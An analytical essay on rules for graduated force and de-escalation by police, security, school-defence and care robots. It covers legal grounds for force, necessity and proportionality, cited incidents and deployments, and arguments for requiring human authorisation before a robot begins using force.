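# Graduated force and de-escalation rules for robots dealing with people who resist

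## Force, resistance and who may lawfully use force

A care robot is helping a nursing-home resident put on a cardigan. It has drawn one sleeve over her hand and is pulling it towards her elbow when she pulls her arm back. The robot could keep pulling, hold still, speak to her or let go, and someone must decide in advance which it does. Rules on graduated force and de-escalation set out what a robot may do when a person resists it, in what order, and where it must stop. De-escalation means using words, distance, time or other non-forceful means to lower tension and avoid force.

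Robots that patrol streets, guard buildings or carry irritant spray in schools need rules on graduated force and de-escalation as much as robots that help frail people wash and stand up. Most existing rules come from policing and health care. Their drafters assumed that a human would do the restraining, so their terms apply only partly to machines.

### When contact becomes force

Force is physical contact, or a device such as a spray, that someone uses to move, hold, stop or hurt a person against their will. Restraint overlaps with it: holding a person, or using a device or drug, to prevent or reduce their movement. (British and American law each define restraint in more detail.)

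The words "against their will" matter most in the case of the sleeve. When the resident draws back, the robot might pull no harder than before, and its sensor readings might barely change. But it is now using force on her rather than helping her, because she no longer goes along with it.

Institutions differ on whether guiding someone by hand counts as force. The Seattle Police Department's *Use of Force Definitions* (2023) define physical force as any act on a person's body that compels, controls or restrains movement, except pat-downs and incidental touching. Stopping or escorting someone by hand is "de minimis" force, the lowest class, which officers need not report. The Olympia Police Department excludes escorting from its definition of force if the person offers little or no resistance. For English schools, the Department for Education's *Restrictive interventions, including use of reasonable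 force, in schools* (2026) treats holding a pupil's hand on the way to assembly as ordinary contact rather than force.

Under Olympia's rule, which fits the definition above, a guiding hand is contact while the person moves with it and force once she pulls against it. A robot can apply this rule only if it can tell when she is pulling. Seattle's rule doesn't require this ability because it counts the touch as force from the start, so a designer who doubts the robot's sensing may prefer it.

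A robot that stops in a doorway without touching anyone would probably fall outside Seattle's definition, but the Department for Education's terms cover it. Its "seclusion" covers keeping a pupil away from others and preventing them from leaving, whether by blocking the way or by making them believe they will be punished if they leave. Its "restraint" need not involve touch either, and the department's example is taking away a pupil's crutches. A care robot that puts a walking frame out of its owner's reach, perhaps while tidying the room, limits her movement in the same way, and no contact sensor would register it. If the robot in the doorway pushes back against someone trying to squeeze past, that is force as well.

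A shouted order is not force, and Seattle's rules explicitly exclude verbal commands. Pointing a firearm at a person is reportable force there even if the officer never fires, but displaying one is not. By the same reasoning, a robot that shouts "stop" has not used force. If it also aims a spray nozzle at someone's face, that is close enough to force that a cautious drafter would count it.

### Three levels of resistance

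Resistance is anything a person does to refuse or oppose an action directed at them. Police policies commonly sort it into passive, active and assaultive resistance.

A person resists passively by refusing to comply or going limp. Stanford Law School's *Physical Force Policy* (2025) describes someone who does not comply but neither attacks nor tries to flee, such as a person who stands still after being ordered to move. Active resistance involves physical effort but no attack. DUPD, a police department that uses North Carolina's training definitions, gives pulling away as an example. Assaultive resistance is an attack, and New Jersey's *Use of Force Policy* (2020) also includes an imminent threat of one, if it poses a substantial risk of injury to an officer or another person.

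The line between passive and active resistance is less clear than the names suggest. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Force Terms Defined* lists gripping a fixed object and linking arms as passive, although both take some strength. New Jersey counts tensing the body as active. How a robot should classify a stiff arm would therefore depend on the jurisdiction.

Care poses a bigger difficulty because police definitions measure resistance against an officer's lawful command, and a nursing-home resident is under no command to get dressed. Yet the movements are the same. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, a review of research on dementia care, lists moving away, clamping the jaw and stiffening the body among the ways people refuse help, and traces some refusals to the caregiver's own approach, such as not listening. *Description of Process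 and Content of Online Dementia Coaching for Family Caregivers* groups everything from subtle signals and saying "no" to pulling away and striking the caregiver under one heading. The woman with the sleeve is close to an "active resistor" in New Jersey's terms, though a nurse would say she has declined to get dressed.

A level of resistance describes what a person's body is doing, so a robot cannot tell from it whether the person is in the wrong or whether anyone is in danger. New Jersey's assaultive level depends on a risk to an officer or another person, and a resident who slaps at a steel gripper endangers nobody except perhaps herself. Many police departments have used a force continuum, a policy that ranks kinds of force and matches each to a level of resistance. A designer who copied one into a care robot would authorise more force against a frightened woman the harder she tried to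 get away.

### Necessity, proportionality and precaution

Force is necessary only if no less harmful means would achieve the lawful aim. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) require officials to try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and to use force only where other means are ineffective or hold no promise of working. Force that will not work is also unnecessary, and the Department for Education says staff should ask whether intervening is likely to reduce the risk or would make matters worse.

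Proportionality requires that the harm risked by force not exceed the harm it prevents. It does not require Seattle's police officers, for example, to use the same type or amount of force as the person they face, and the more immediate and serious the threat, the more force counts as proportional.

In the case of the sleeve, the lawful aim is to keep the resident warm and dressed. Waiting ten minutes would achieve that, and a shawl or a carer she likes better might too, so continuing to pull fails the test of necessity. Even if nothing else would get the cardigan on, pulling would be disproportionate, because it would risk tearing a frail person's skin or wrenching her shoulder to prevent a cold arm. The same grip could pass both tests if she were stepping off a kerb into traffic.

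Existing policies often combine necessity and proportionality. Seattle's policy includes proportionality in its definition of "necessary", and the Department for Education lists "the least amount of force" under proportionality, although it is strictly a test of necessity. Courts can work with this overlap, but software needs to make two separate comparisons, one between this force and the alternatives to it, and one between the harm it risks and the harm it prevents. The robot must keep making both comparisons for as long as it is holding someone, because a grip that was necessary at the kerb is unnecessary once the person is back on the pavement.

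Precaution is the duty to plan, equip and act beforehand so that force is seldom needed and any injury is minor. The United Nations asks governments to give officers shields and helmets, so they need weapons less, and to evaluate non-lethal weapons carefully for the risk to bystanders. Officers who are about to use firearms should normally warn people and give them time to respond, and anyone injured should get medical aid as soon as possible. The Department for Education recommends that school staff draw up behaviour support plans with pupils who are likely to become distressed and with their parents.

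Human staff take some precautions on the spot, by slowing down or changing their tone. A robot can do so only within the range its designers gave it. By the time the resident pulls back, the designers have already chosen how fast the arm can move, how hard it can grip and whether the robot asks her before it starts.

### Who may use force, and on what ground

Force can be necessary and proportionate but still unlawful if the person using it has no legal ground for doing so. These grounds depend largely on the person's role.

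Police officers have the widest powers to use force. The United Nations defines law enforcement officials as officers of the law who exercise police powers, "especially the powers of arrest or detention". An officer can start a confrontation by stopping or arresting someone who has attacked nobody, and may use force if that person resists. American courts judge that force by whether it was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh explains in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that the standard makes allowance for frightened human officers who must decide in a split second.

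Some other jobs come with narrower powers to use force. All staff in English schools may use reasonable force to stop a pupil from causing injury, committing an offence, damaging property or causing disorder, but never as punishment. This power belongs to members of staff, and a school's patrol robot is not a member of staff.

Private guards usually have much less legal authority than police, and so does a security company's robot compared with a police robot of the same make. In most common-law countries a guard can arrest people only as any member of the public can, and otherwise relies on the property owner's rights, such as the right to tell trespassers to leave and to remove them with reasonable force if they refuse. In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 limits citizen's arrest to the more serious (indictable) offences, and to cases where waiting for a constable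 is not practicable. Many American states also let shopkeepers hold a suspected thief for a reasonable time.

Defence of oneself or of others needs no office at all. Anyone may use reasonable force against an attack that is under way or about to happen, and the ground disappears when the danger does. (Whether it could ever cover force to protect the robot itself is a matter of dispute.)

Protective care is the hardest of the grounds to apply. A carer may sometimes act against a person's wishes to keep that person from harm, but only if the person cannot make the decision in question. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* points out that the ability to decide varies over time in the same person and is often specific to a task. Someone who cannot manage her medicines may still be able to decide whether to wear a cardigan. A robot therefore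 cannot tell from a diagnosis stored in its settings whether a person can make a particular decision at that moment.

The ground for using force also does not cover everything that would benefit a person. *Autonomy conquers all*, a study of nurses who visit people with dementia at home, quotes a nurse on a patient who went for months without a shower. The nurses now have permission to help her wash, but the nurse said "we cannot carry them into the shower" and added that sometimes they have to accept the best they can manage.

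### Whose authority the robot acts under

Any force a robot uses must rest on some person's authority, because none of these grounds applies to the robot itself. It is not an officer, a member of staff or a citizen, even in a police car or a nursing home.

One existing legal model is the Los Angeles sheriff's department's "medical assistance force", in which a deputy restrains someone under the immediate direction and supervision of a doctor, a nurse or other medical staff. The force must still be reasonable, proportional and apparently necessary. A robot could act for a nurse in much the same way, with the large difference that a deputy can refuse an order they think is wrong.

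In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari argue that police robots should not automatically have the powers of police officers. They separate rules that constrain officers from rules that empower them. The constraints should mostly apply to robots too, because an arbitrary search harms a person just as much when a machine carries it out. The powers often should not carry over, because the reasons for them may not apply. For example, an American officer may pat down a person during a stop for the officer's own protection, but that reason doesn't apply to a robot whose operator is miles away. Before extending any power, they would ask whether people want robots doing the job at all. I see little wrong with the distinction, which leaves the burden of justification on whoever wants the robot to have the power.

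A usable rule names the person or role entitled to use force, their legal ground for using it and the aim it serves. For example, a robot might grip someone's forearm in a corridor. If that person is a confused resident heading for an open stairwell, the ground is protective care and the nurse in charge has the authority. If it is a visitor who is hitting the nurse, the ground is defence of another person. If it is a burglar on his way out, the only ground left is the narrow right of citizen's arrest, and even that may not apply. The grip is the same in each case, but its legal ground and the point at which it must end are different.

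Naming someone also establishes who is accountable for a mistake. Under the United Nations' principles, superiors are responsible if they give unlawful orders, or if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it. The principles also protect officials who refuse to carry out an unlawful order, but a robot will reject such an order only if someone has designed it to do so.

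### Remote control and autonomy in one incident

A teleoperated robot is controlled by a human operator at a distance, while an autonomous robot chooses at least some of its own actions. In Dallas in 2016, police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of plastic explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Joh notes that the robot was remotely controlled and could not make its own decisions.

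Most cases are more mixed. Isaacs and colleagues describe a spectrum of autonomy. Near one end, an operator steers while the robot avoids collisions by itself or helps with gripping. Further along, the operator sends the robot somewhere and watches, ready to override it. At the far end, the operator sets only a general goal, such as patrolling a car park. The same robot can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. According to Joh, the Chinese patrol robot AnBot patrols on its own, but grabs people or uses its electric riot-control tool only on a remote operator's command.

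The mode of control can change within a minute. Suppose a robot of that kind is patrolling a yard with nobody watching. It finds a man by the fence and decides on its own to stop in his path. An operator comes on the line, talks to him, and orders the arm to take hold of his wrist, while software in the gripper sets how tightly it holds. The man tries to twist away, the radio link drops, and the robot must decide by itself whether to hold on or let go.

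Calling this machine "teleoperated" would hide most of what happened to the man, so the blocking, the grab, the tightness of the grip and the continued hold each need their own label. Even the grab is less clearly the operator's if he ordered it because his screen showed the man as hostile. Joh warns that keeping a human in the loop may mean little when that human cannot tell how the robot reached its conclusion.

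Any authority the operator had covered the grab he ordered, but it is hard to see whose authority covers the hold after the robot loses its link to him. A rule for that situation should either require the robot to let go and move away without dropping, trapping or falling on the person, or name the human responsible for anything else it does.

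## What police, security and care robots do today when a person resists

When a person ignores or refuses them, most robots that meet the public today record what happened and send it to a human, but take no physical action. Police have occasionally used robots to kill, gas, pin or disarm people, with a human operator in control each time. In 2026, American schools began installing a drone system whose operators follow a planned sequence of increasing force. Care robots are often already touching the person when she refuses.

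### Robots that watch and report

On 1 May 2026 the traffic police in Hangzhou, China, put 15 humanoid robots on duty around the West Lake scenic area. The robots make traffic gestures in time with the signals, steer pedestrians and cyclists away from violations and give tourists directions. *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that when a robot spots a violation, it records it and sends the recording to the traffic police, who decide whether to act on it. The robots cannot issue penalties or detain anyone. Popa attributes this limit to their design, and notes that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers rather than to equipment.

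If a jaywalker ignores one of these robots, the robot therefore only reports them. A human can discard the report if the robot misread the scene, but couldn't undo a mistaken grab.

Patrol robots in the United States mostly work the same way. In 2023 New York City stationed a K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, in the Times Square subway station for about half the year. It weighed 400 pounds and had cameras and a help button, but no arms. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* reports observers' complaints that it rarely left its charging pad and that a human usually accompanied it. The city did not bring it back after the trial.

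A robot with no means of using force can still hurt someone. In 2016, the parents of a 16-month-old boy said a Knightscope K5 had knocked him down and run over his foot at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run into it. In either case, a 400-pound mobile robot needs contact limits even if it is used only for surveillance.

Some police forces also use drones to talk to people. In January 2026 sheriff's deputies in Tulsa, Oklahoma, were looking for a man with a gun who had reportedly tried to shoot himself and was a suspect in a recent shooting. DroneXL (2026) reported that a deputy spoke to him through a drone from 200 yards away, and that the man lay down and surrendered. The distance probably helped, since the deputy had less reason to fear being shot. But this is only one success, and news outlets would have been less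 likely to report it if the man had ignored the drone.

Other people have attacked the machine. In August 2026, a man in Portland, Oregon, damaged a drone and a robot that police had sent into a home to find him. Officers then sent in a dog, which subdued him even though he hit it with a pipe (Police1, *Ore. suspect arrested after attacking K-9 with pipe*, 2026). *Suspect Destroys S.C. Police Drone, Injures K-9 During Lengthy Standoff* (2026) describes another case from the same month, in South Carolina. The Portland machines used no force, but the man still ended up fighting a dog. Rules for a robot that only watches should therefore also cover what its owners may do after someone breaks it. Damage to a drone would be a poor reason on its own to send in a dog, because it injures nobody.

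### Force chosen by an operator

The best-known case is still from 2016, when Dallas police became the first American police force to use a robot to kill someone. A grand jury later found the killing justified.

In the same year, in Los Angeles County, a robot with a claw took a gun from a suspect, so nobody had to get within reach of him. If the alternative was for deputies to rush an armed man, the claw was the less harmful means and so the better choice under the test of necessity.

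In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself, according to Governing. When he fled the room, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down.

These were two uses of force, and each needs its own justification. The gas was meant to bring out a man who refused to leave, and the pinning was meant to stop one who was running away. Running away is active resistance at most, unless he was also threatening someone. Pinning also carried a different risk, because large bomb-disposal robots can weigh several hundred pounds and an operator watching through a camera cannot feel how hard the machine is pressing on a man's chest. These robots are designed to handle dangerous objects, so they are unlikely to have a sensor or a limit for holding a person down. A police force that owns one should decide in advance whether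 its operators may ever use it to pin someone.

Deputies in Sacramento County, California, improvised a gentler method on 18 June 2026. They had surrounded a house while looking for a wanted parolee who had reportedly been seen with a firearm earlier and was not answering negotiators. A drone found him in the corner of a garage, holding a knife. The deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. They attached a strong magnet to the drone, flew it towards his hand, pulled the knife away and took him into custody.

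In *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*, Bindman describes the man as apparently unconscious and quotes officials who called the operation a "nationwide first". If he was unconscious, he wasn't resisting, so the case provides little evidence of how the magnet would work on someone who was. A man who felt the knife move might grip it harder or slash at the drone. Even so, the deputies risked little by trying, because the worst likely outcome was a broken drone.

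Some police forces give their operators less discretion. The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC, for example, bans all weapons on its drones, including less-lethal ones.

### The school drones' sequence of force

Campus Guardian Angel is a system of small drones for confronting people who attack schools. Its maker, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, keeps the drones in boxes around the building. A teacher raises the alarm with an app or a panic button, and pilots in Austin control the drones over the internet. Humans decide when to use force, but the company has set the steps in advance.

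Its chief executive, Justin Marston, described them to Prieur (2025), in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*:

1. The drone sounds a siren, and the attacker hears an order to drop the gun, lie down and surrender.
2. If he does not surrender, the pilot covers him in pepper spray.
3. If he still doesn't stop, the pilot flies drones into him at 50 or 60 mph, which Marston compared to a blow from a baseball bat.

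The Washington Times (2025) also lists flash-bang grenades, used between the spray and the ramming. The company aims to confront an attacker within 15 seconds and to "degrade or incapacitate" him within 50 or 60, which leaves 35 to 45 seconds for all the steps, including the time he has to obey.

Bill King, a co-founder, told ClickOrlando (2026) that the team would need to "escalate a lot faster" if an attacker were already shooting into classrooms, as in the 2018 massacre in Parkland, Florida. That is sensible, because the attacker could kill more children while the team warned him. But it means that the published order of steps is a default, and that someone must judge in seconds whether to depart from it.

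In the last step, the drones fly into the person. The Washington Times gives their weight as 4 to 6 pounds, so at 60 mph each carries roughly 650 to 980 joules of kinetic energy, at least five times that of a baseball thrown at 95 mph. Police1 reported that Marston told Texas lawmakers a hit at 60 to 70 mph "is less lethal, but it will cause significant injury". He said the team would keep sending waves of drones until the person was incapacitated or the police arrived.

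Marston did not mention surrender as a reason to stop the waves, although the first step is to ask for it and the company has rehearsed it in demonstrations. A written rule would need to include surrender and define what it looks like in someone who has just been pepper-sprayed in the face and may be unable to see, hear an order over the siren or lie still.

The sequence resembles a police force continuum, except in how the team treats attacks on the machine. On a continuum, a suspect who attacks an officer has reached the highest level of resistance. But King told WPTV that if an attacker shoots at a drone, "we love that", because he is then not shooting at anyone else. A drone has no life to defend, so the team can ignore an attack on it and consider only the danger to people.

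#### Who gives the order

Published accounts disagree about who authorises force. The Washington Times reported in November 2025 that only a sworn officer of the school district could do so. In DW's video report *Could drones help stop school shootings in the US?* (2026), a commander in Austin makes that decision. The commander in the video is the company's director of tactical operations, a former school police officer. He says the pilots are champion drone racers with no background in law enforcement, and that "their job is just to fly the drone".

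The company may have changed its procedure between the two reports, or the procedure may vary by district. The difference matters legally because a sworn officer has police powers, while a company employee in another state would probably have to rely on defence of others. That defence is strong while a gunman is shooting but much weaker once he has dropped the gun and run. Georgia also intends to try the drones in some schools that have no police officer, and it is hard to see how a sworn officer could authorise force there within seconds unless one were always on call.

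The drones could also be launched for threats short of an active shooter. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could if a student pulled a knife.

#### Schools and costs

By the middle of 2026 at least nine schools were due to get the drones: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The first was Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students and planned for 39 drones. In October 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) described the system there as installed.

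The number of schools in Georgia was less certain. WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* reported that one chosen school had dropped out, that the state had picked a replacement, and that the other four were still deciding whether to take part. Marston nevertheless counted five Georgia schools in an August interview with CNN.

Florida paid $557,000 for the first year of its school-safety drone program and added $564,500 in its next budget, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026). Georgia set aside $550,000. The Colorado school, a public charter, is paying for its own program.

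Estimates of the drones' cost per student vary widely. Marguerite Roza, who studies education finance at Georgetown University, put it at about $20 a year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. A company spokesperson told The Texas Tribune it was about $8 a month, or $96 a year. Florida's first grant works out at about $186,000 per school, or $109 per student at a school the size of Deltona, so the company's figure looks closer to what states are paying. That is still less than half the cost of an officer, but the drones do much less, since an officer can also deal with the ordinary fights and thefts that make up most of the job.

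#### What supporters and critics say

*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported in May that no one had used the drones against a real attacker, and no later report describes such a use. The company has tested them in simulations, on mannequins and in drills with police and actors.

Supporters mainly argue that the drones can respond faster than police. Marston says most of the shooting in an attack happens in the first 120 seconds, while police take minutes to arrive. The sheriff of Volusia County, which includes Deltona, called the drones "the future". The Georgia legislator who pushed for the funding thinks they could protect schools without an officer on site.

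Several critics doubt that the drones would reach the attacker or stop him. The drones cannot fly through closed doors, although they can break some windows. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that attackers move quickly and that several teachers often press their alarms at once, which makes it hard to know where to send the drones. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms, told The Washington Times that a killer can keep shooting despite distractions, but that any distraction is better than nothing.

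Curtis Lavarello, who leads another school security firm, worries more about mistakes. He told the Inquirer that the drones might hit a fleeing student, or that a remote pilot might mistake a police officer for the attacker, especially after a false alarm. In *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, Von Quednow describes a false alarm in Baltimore County in October 2025, when an AI security system flagged a student's empty chip bag as a possible firearm. That system was unrelated to the drones, but a teacher under stress can make a similar mistake. In *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, Yona asks who would be liable if a drone hit the wrong child, but doesn't answer the question. The company says it has insurance of up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a flash grenade or pepper round.

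Lavarello's objection is more directly relevant to rules for force than the doubts about effectiveness are. If an attacker is already firing, even a drone that only distracts him could save lives, and hurting him is plainly proportionate. The difficult cases are those in which the person on camera is not the attacker. The most important safeguard in those cases is confirming whether the person is the attacker before spraying. No published version of the sequence lists this step, although WABE reports the company's claim that the drones can confirm who the shooter is.

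Florida's planned review will not settle much of this. The state intends to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. But the United States has about 100,000 public schools and a few dozen school shootings a year, so the chance of a shooting at any of nine schools in a given year is well under 1%. The drones could be in place for many years without being used against an attacker, and they might well be used in a false alarm first. Marston has said he wants a formal study in a peer-reviewed journal, and his company has applied for grants to pay for one.

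An earlier proposal would have put Tasers on drones. The head of Axon, which makes the Taser stun device, proposed it in 2022 after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Most of the company's ethics board resigned in protest (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*), and Axon halted the work. The board had feared that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would take them over. Both concerns also apply to pepper spray.

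### Care robots

Robots that work in homes and hospitals have no sequence of this kind. Many avoid the problem by leaving the last movement to the person. The Obi feeding arm, for example, brings a spoon to a spot near the mouth that a carer has chosen, and the person leans forward to eat. If the person turns away, the spoon does not follow. Hospital robots such as Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics, carry medicines and samples between departments and do not need to touch patients.

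Dressing, washing and lifting require physical contact, and most of the robots that do these jobs are still prototypes. In *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), Wang, Sun, Erickson and Held tested a robot arm that pulled a sleeve onto 17 volunteers. The volunteers held their arms still and wanted the trial to succeed, so the trial shows how well a robot can dress someone who cooperates but provides almost no evidence about what happens when a resident pulls her arm out of a cardigan.

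Robots that lift and turn people are heavier, and the risks are greater. AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, has rolled a man onto his side in a demonstration, as carers do to change nappies and prevent bedsores. Its developers hope to have it ready for care work around 2030. E-BAR, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2025, follows a person with a pair of supporting handlebars and inflates airbags to catch her if she falls. Its sensors may not distinguish a fall from a person deliberately sinking to the floor because she doesn't want to walk, in which case the airbags would hold her up against her will.

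None of these care robots is built to restrain anyone, and no maker appears to sell one for that purpose, but a machine can restrain a person without being designed to. Someone who objects while hanging in the sling of a powered patient lift cannot get down by herself, because a carer holds the controls. The emergency stop leaves her in the air. A lifting robot therefore needs separate commands for "stop" and "let go", and "let go" must include lowering her onto something safe.

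The usual safeguards, such as stop buttons and force limits, deal with collisions and faults. They may well halt a robot when someone pulls away hard, but they do not detect that the person is refusing, so nothing prevents the robot from starting again a moment later. This is probably the largest gap in current practice for designers of care robots.

### Announced plans

Singapore plans to use humanoid robots in policing and prisons by 2028. Prisons will be a harder setting than Hangzhou's lakeside, because prisoners regularly refuse orders and staff sometimes respond with force. A humanoid there could still follow the Hangzhou model by reporting a refusal and leaving the response to a nearby officer.

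Officials from the US Department of Homeland Security have attended at least one presentation by Foundation, a company that makes humanoid robots for military use. Wilkins (2026) reports this in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, citing Fox News, and adds that any contract is some way off. Foundation has already sent two of its robots to the front in Ukraine, apparently for reconnaissance.

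The company's founder, Sankaet Pathak, wants the robots to fill the gaps between watchtowers and drones on the Mexican border and reduce the need for human staff. He asks why there are still humans at the border if drones and watchtowers can do everything. One reason is that border agents stop and detain people. A robot that took over their patrols would need either the authority to use force or an agent close enough to step in when someone doesn't stop.

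## Deciding whether a robot may use force at all

A rule-writer first has to choose among four policies. The first bans the robot from using force on anyone. The second lets it touch people against their will only to protect them from harm. The third lets a human operator use the robot's less-lethal weapons, such as pepper spray, to stop a person without killing them. The fourth lets the robot decide by itself to use force.

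Most published arguments about civilian robots concern the police, because armed robots outside warfare have so far appeared mainly in policing and school security. But a law aimed at police robots can also apply to care homes, sometimes by accident.

### The four policies

The American Civil Liberties Union of Florida recommends the strictest policy, a law forbidding robots to use any force against people, "including pushing, nudging, or pressing them". Police could keep their bomb-disposal robots. A care robot could still dress a resident who cooperates, but it would have to stop if she pulled her arm back.

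Even a total ban on force needs an exception for safe release, so that a robot holding a woman up may keep supporting her while it lowers her. The drafter should also decide whether the robot may stand in someone's way, because a ban on force alone would still allow it.

A policy of protective contact would let a robot catch the arm of a confused resident who is about to walk into an open stairwell, but not pull a violent visitor off a nurse. Its appeal is that the person who bears the risk of being gripped also gets the benefit. But "for her own good" can be stretched to justify forcing a resident into a cardigan, so the rule should permit a hold only to prevent imminent serious physical harm and require the robot to let go when the danger ends.

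Several police departments want robots that an operator can use to apply less-lethal force. The term "less-lethal" can mislead. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh notes that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. Some officers had used the device improperly, and some of the dead had medical weaknesses nobody knew about. Anyone who permits robots to carry such weapons should expect an occasional death.

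Few people openly advocate letting robots use force autonomously. A vice president of iRobot, which once worked with Taser on an armed robot, said there was "no way" the company would let a robot use force on its own. Joh points out that this was company policy, not a technical limit. Joh would ban such robots at least until there are rules on control, security and accountability.

### A robot has no life to protect

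American police may use deadly force against a suspect who threatens serious physical harm to the officer or to others. Courts also give great weight to an officer's fear for their own life, even if the fear is mistaken. A robot has no life to lose, and Joh reasons that if the law treats it as mere property, it should not be permitted to defend itself, even when doing police work. Isaacs and colleagues likewise think that firing at a police robot hardly gives the police grounds to use force on the shooter.

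Joh is less sure that a robot is mere property. People may find it cruel to abuse a sociable robot even if they wouldn't mind a man smashing his lawn mower, and the dismemberment of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in 2015 raised fresh concern. If the law came to protect robots somewhat as it protects animals, perhaps a robot could use proportional, non-lethal force to save itself, with a human's approval. However, animal cruelty laws are a weak basis for that, because they punish people for needless violence but don't give the animal a right to use force in its own defense.

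Ordinary property law offers a better reply. In most common-law countries an owner may use moderate force to stop someone damaging his belongings, so a guard may push a vandal away from a parked car. The usual reason a robot shouldn't do the same to protect itself is that it can instead drive off, sound an alarm and film the vandal, and its owner can claim the cost of repairs later. A shove from a 400-pound machine is also much more dangerous than a guard's.

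This argument still allows a robot to use force to defend other people. A man who shoots at a robot in a crowded street endangers everyone behind it. The company behind the school drones welcomes shots at them, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that bullets that miss may hit children who are running away. An attack on a robot that is carrying a patient also endangers the patient. In both cases, the rule should justify force by the danger to people and give no weight to damage to the robot.

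Isaacs and colleagues give an example of rewriting a police power this way. When officers arrest someone at home, they may make a quick "protective sweep" of the building to protect themselves and others inside. For robots, the power might apply only if officers have reason to believe that other people are there. A drafter can treat each existing force rule the same way, by removing danger to the officer as a justification and keeping whatever is still justified without it.

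A robot has no life to protect, which rules out force in its own defence but does not by itself justify a total ban. Police also use force to make arrests and to stop people running away, as when the Lubbock operators pinned a fleeing man. Those grounds may still apply to a robot because they do not depend on anyone's fear.

### What distance does to the operator

Supporters of armed robots say that police would use less force if they operated from a distance. An officer facing an armed man is frightened, and fear impairs judgement. An operator in a van can hold fire while the situation is unclear and give a negotiator time to arrive. The operator may also be able to use a milder weapon through the robot, such as a Taser, whose range is so short that officers often cannot get close enough to an armed person to use one. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) adds that police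 would have fewer chances to misbehave if robots replaced some face-to-face encounters.

Critics expect operators to use force more readily from a distance. Isaacs and colleagues warn that an operator may come to see a figure on a screen rather than a person, and they quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game and admitted that it could get "a little bloodthirsty". Several people watching the same feed may each feel less responsible for the decision, although a group could also restrain an impulsive member. Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, worries more that police will send armed robots more often if they are cheap and put no officer at risk.

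These predictions are compatible. Operators could be more patient in each encounter while police use more force overall, because they send armed robots to many calls that once ended with a conversation. To measure the effect, a department would have to count uses of force both per robot deployment and per call from the public. Evidence from military drones is suggestive at best, since their pilots are fighting an enemy and a police operator is supposed to bring the suspect out alive. Isaacs and colleagues say the question needs more study.

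A simpler objection to the supporters' case is that most of the benefit of distance does not require a weapon. Police in Chula Vista, California, send camera drones to emergency calls. After one report of a man waving a gun, the drone's operator saw that it was a cigarette lighter and told the officers who were on their way. In nearly a quarter of cases, operators closed the call without sending anyone. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that mental health workers could watch the video and choose the response, because a responder who is out of danger need not be a police officer.

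Arming the robot is useful only when waiting and talking have failed and someone must act, as happened with Lubbock's barricaded suspect. The rule for such cases can still be narrow. As long as nobody else is in danger, an operator who is safe should have to keep waiting, and should not be able to justify force by the need to act quickly, as an officer on the spot can.

Operating a robot from a distance also adds risks, because the radio link can fail and someone can hack the controls. Hackers who take over a robot can spy through it or drive it into people, and if it is armed, they can also use its weapon.

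### Whether a machine can make the judgement

Police must decide whether a person is a threat, whether force is necessary and how much would be too much. In a 2016 conference paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro asks whether robots of the foreseeable future could meet these requirements. He is especially concerned with people who need different treatment, such as children, pregnant women, people in a mental or medical crisis, and people who are deaf or blind or use a cane. A deaf man may not respond to a shouted order because he didn't hear it, and a robot that treated his silence as defiance would wrongly escalate.

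Few people dispute his first premise, that lawful force requires these judgements. Part of his second premise, that machines cannot make them, has become weaker. A robot can learn to recognise raised hands, and image-recognition systems in 2026 can pick out a wheelchair or a white cane far better than those of 2016. Recognising what is in a scene is still easier than working out what a man intends to do with the knife he is holding, or whether he would put it down if everyone backed away. Designers also have few recordings of real violent encounters to test a robot on, and the people in staged ones are not truly terrified.

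The law forgives human officers' reasonable mistakes about people, partly because officers may be frightened. Joh asks whether a robot, which feels no fear, should get a narrower margin for error. A stricter standard may also be justified because an error in shared software affects everyone who meets any robot running it, while an officer's bad habit affects only the people that officer meets.

A robot's errors may also affect some groups more than others. Asaro gives the examples of automatic taps that fail to detect dark-skinned hands and colour film that manufacturers tuned to give white faces more tonal range. Even a robot without such faults will spend more time in neighbourhoods that are already heavily policed if police use past arrest records to plan its patrols. It will then make more stops there and produce data that seem to justify still more patrols.

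Asaro responded by asking researchers who study human–robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violent force. For people writing rules, the objection suggests treating the start of force differently from its end. Wrongly grabbing a deaf man is an assault on behalf of the robot's owner, which is worse than wrongly letting a burglar go. Software may therefore decide alone to back away or release someone, as long as release is physically safe, but a human should decide whether to begin using force.

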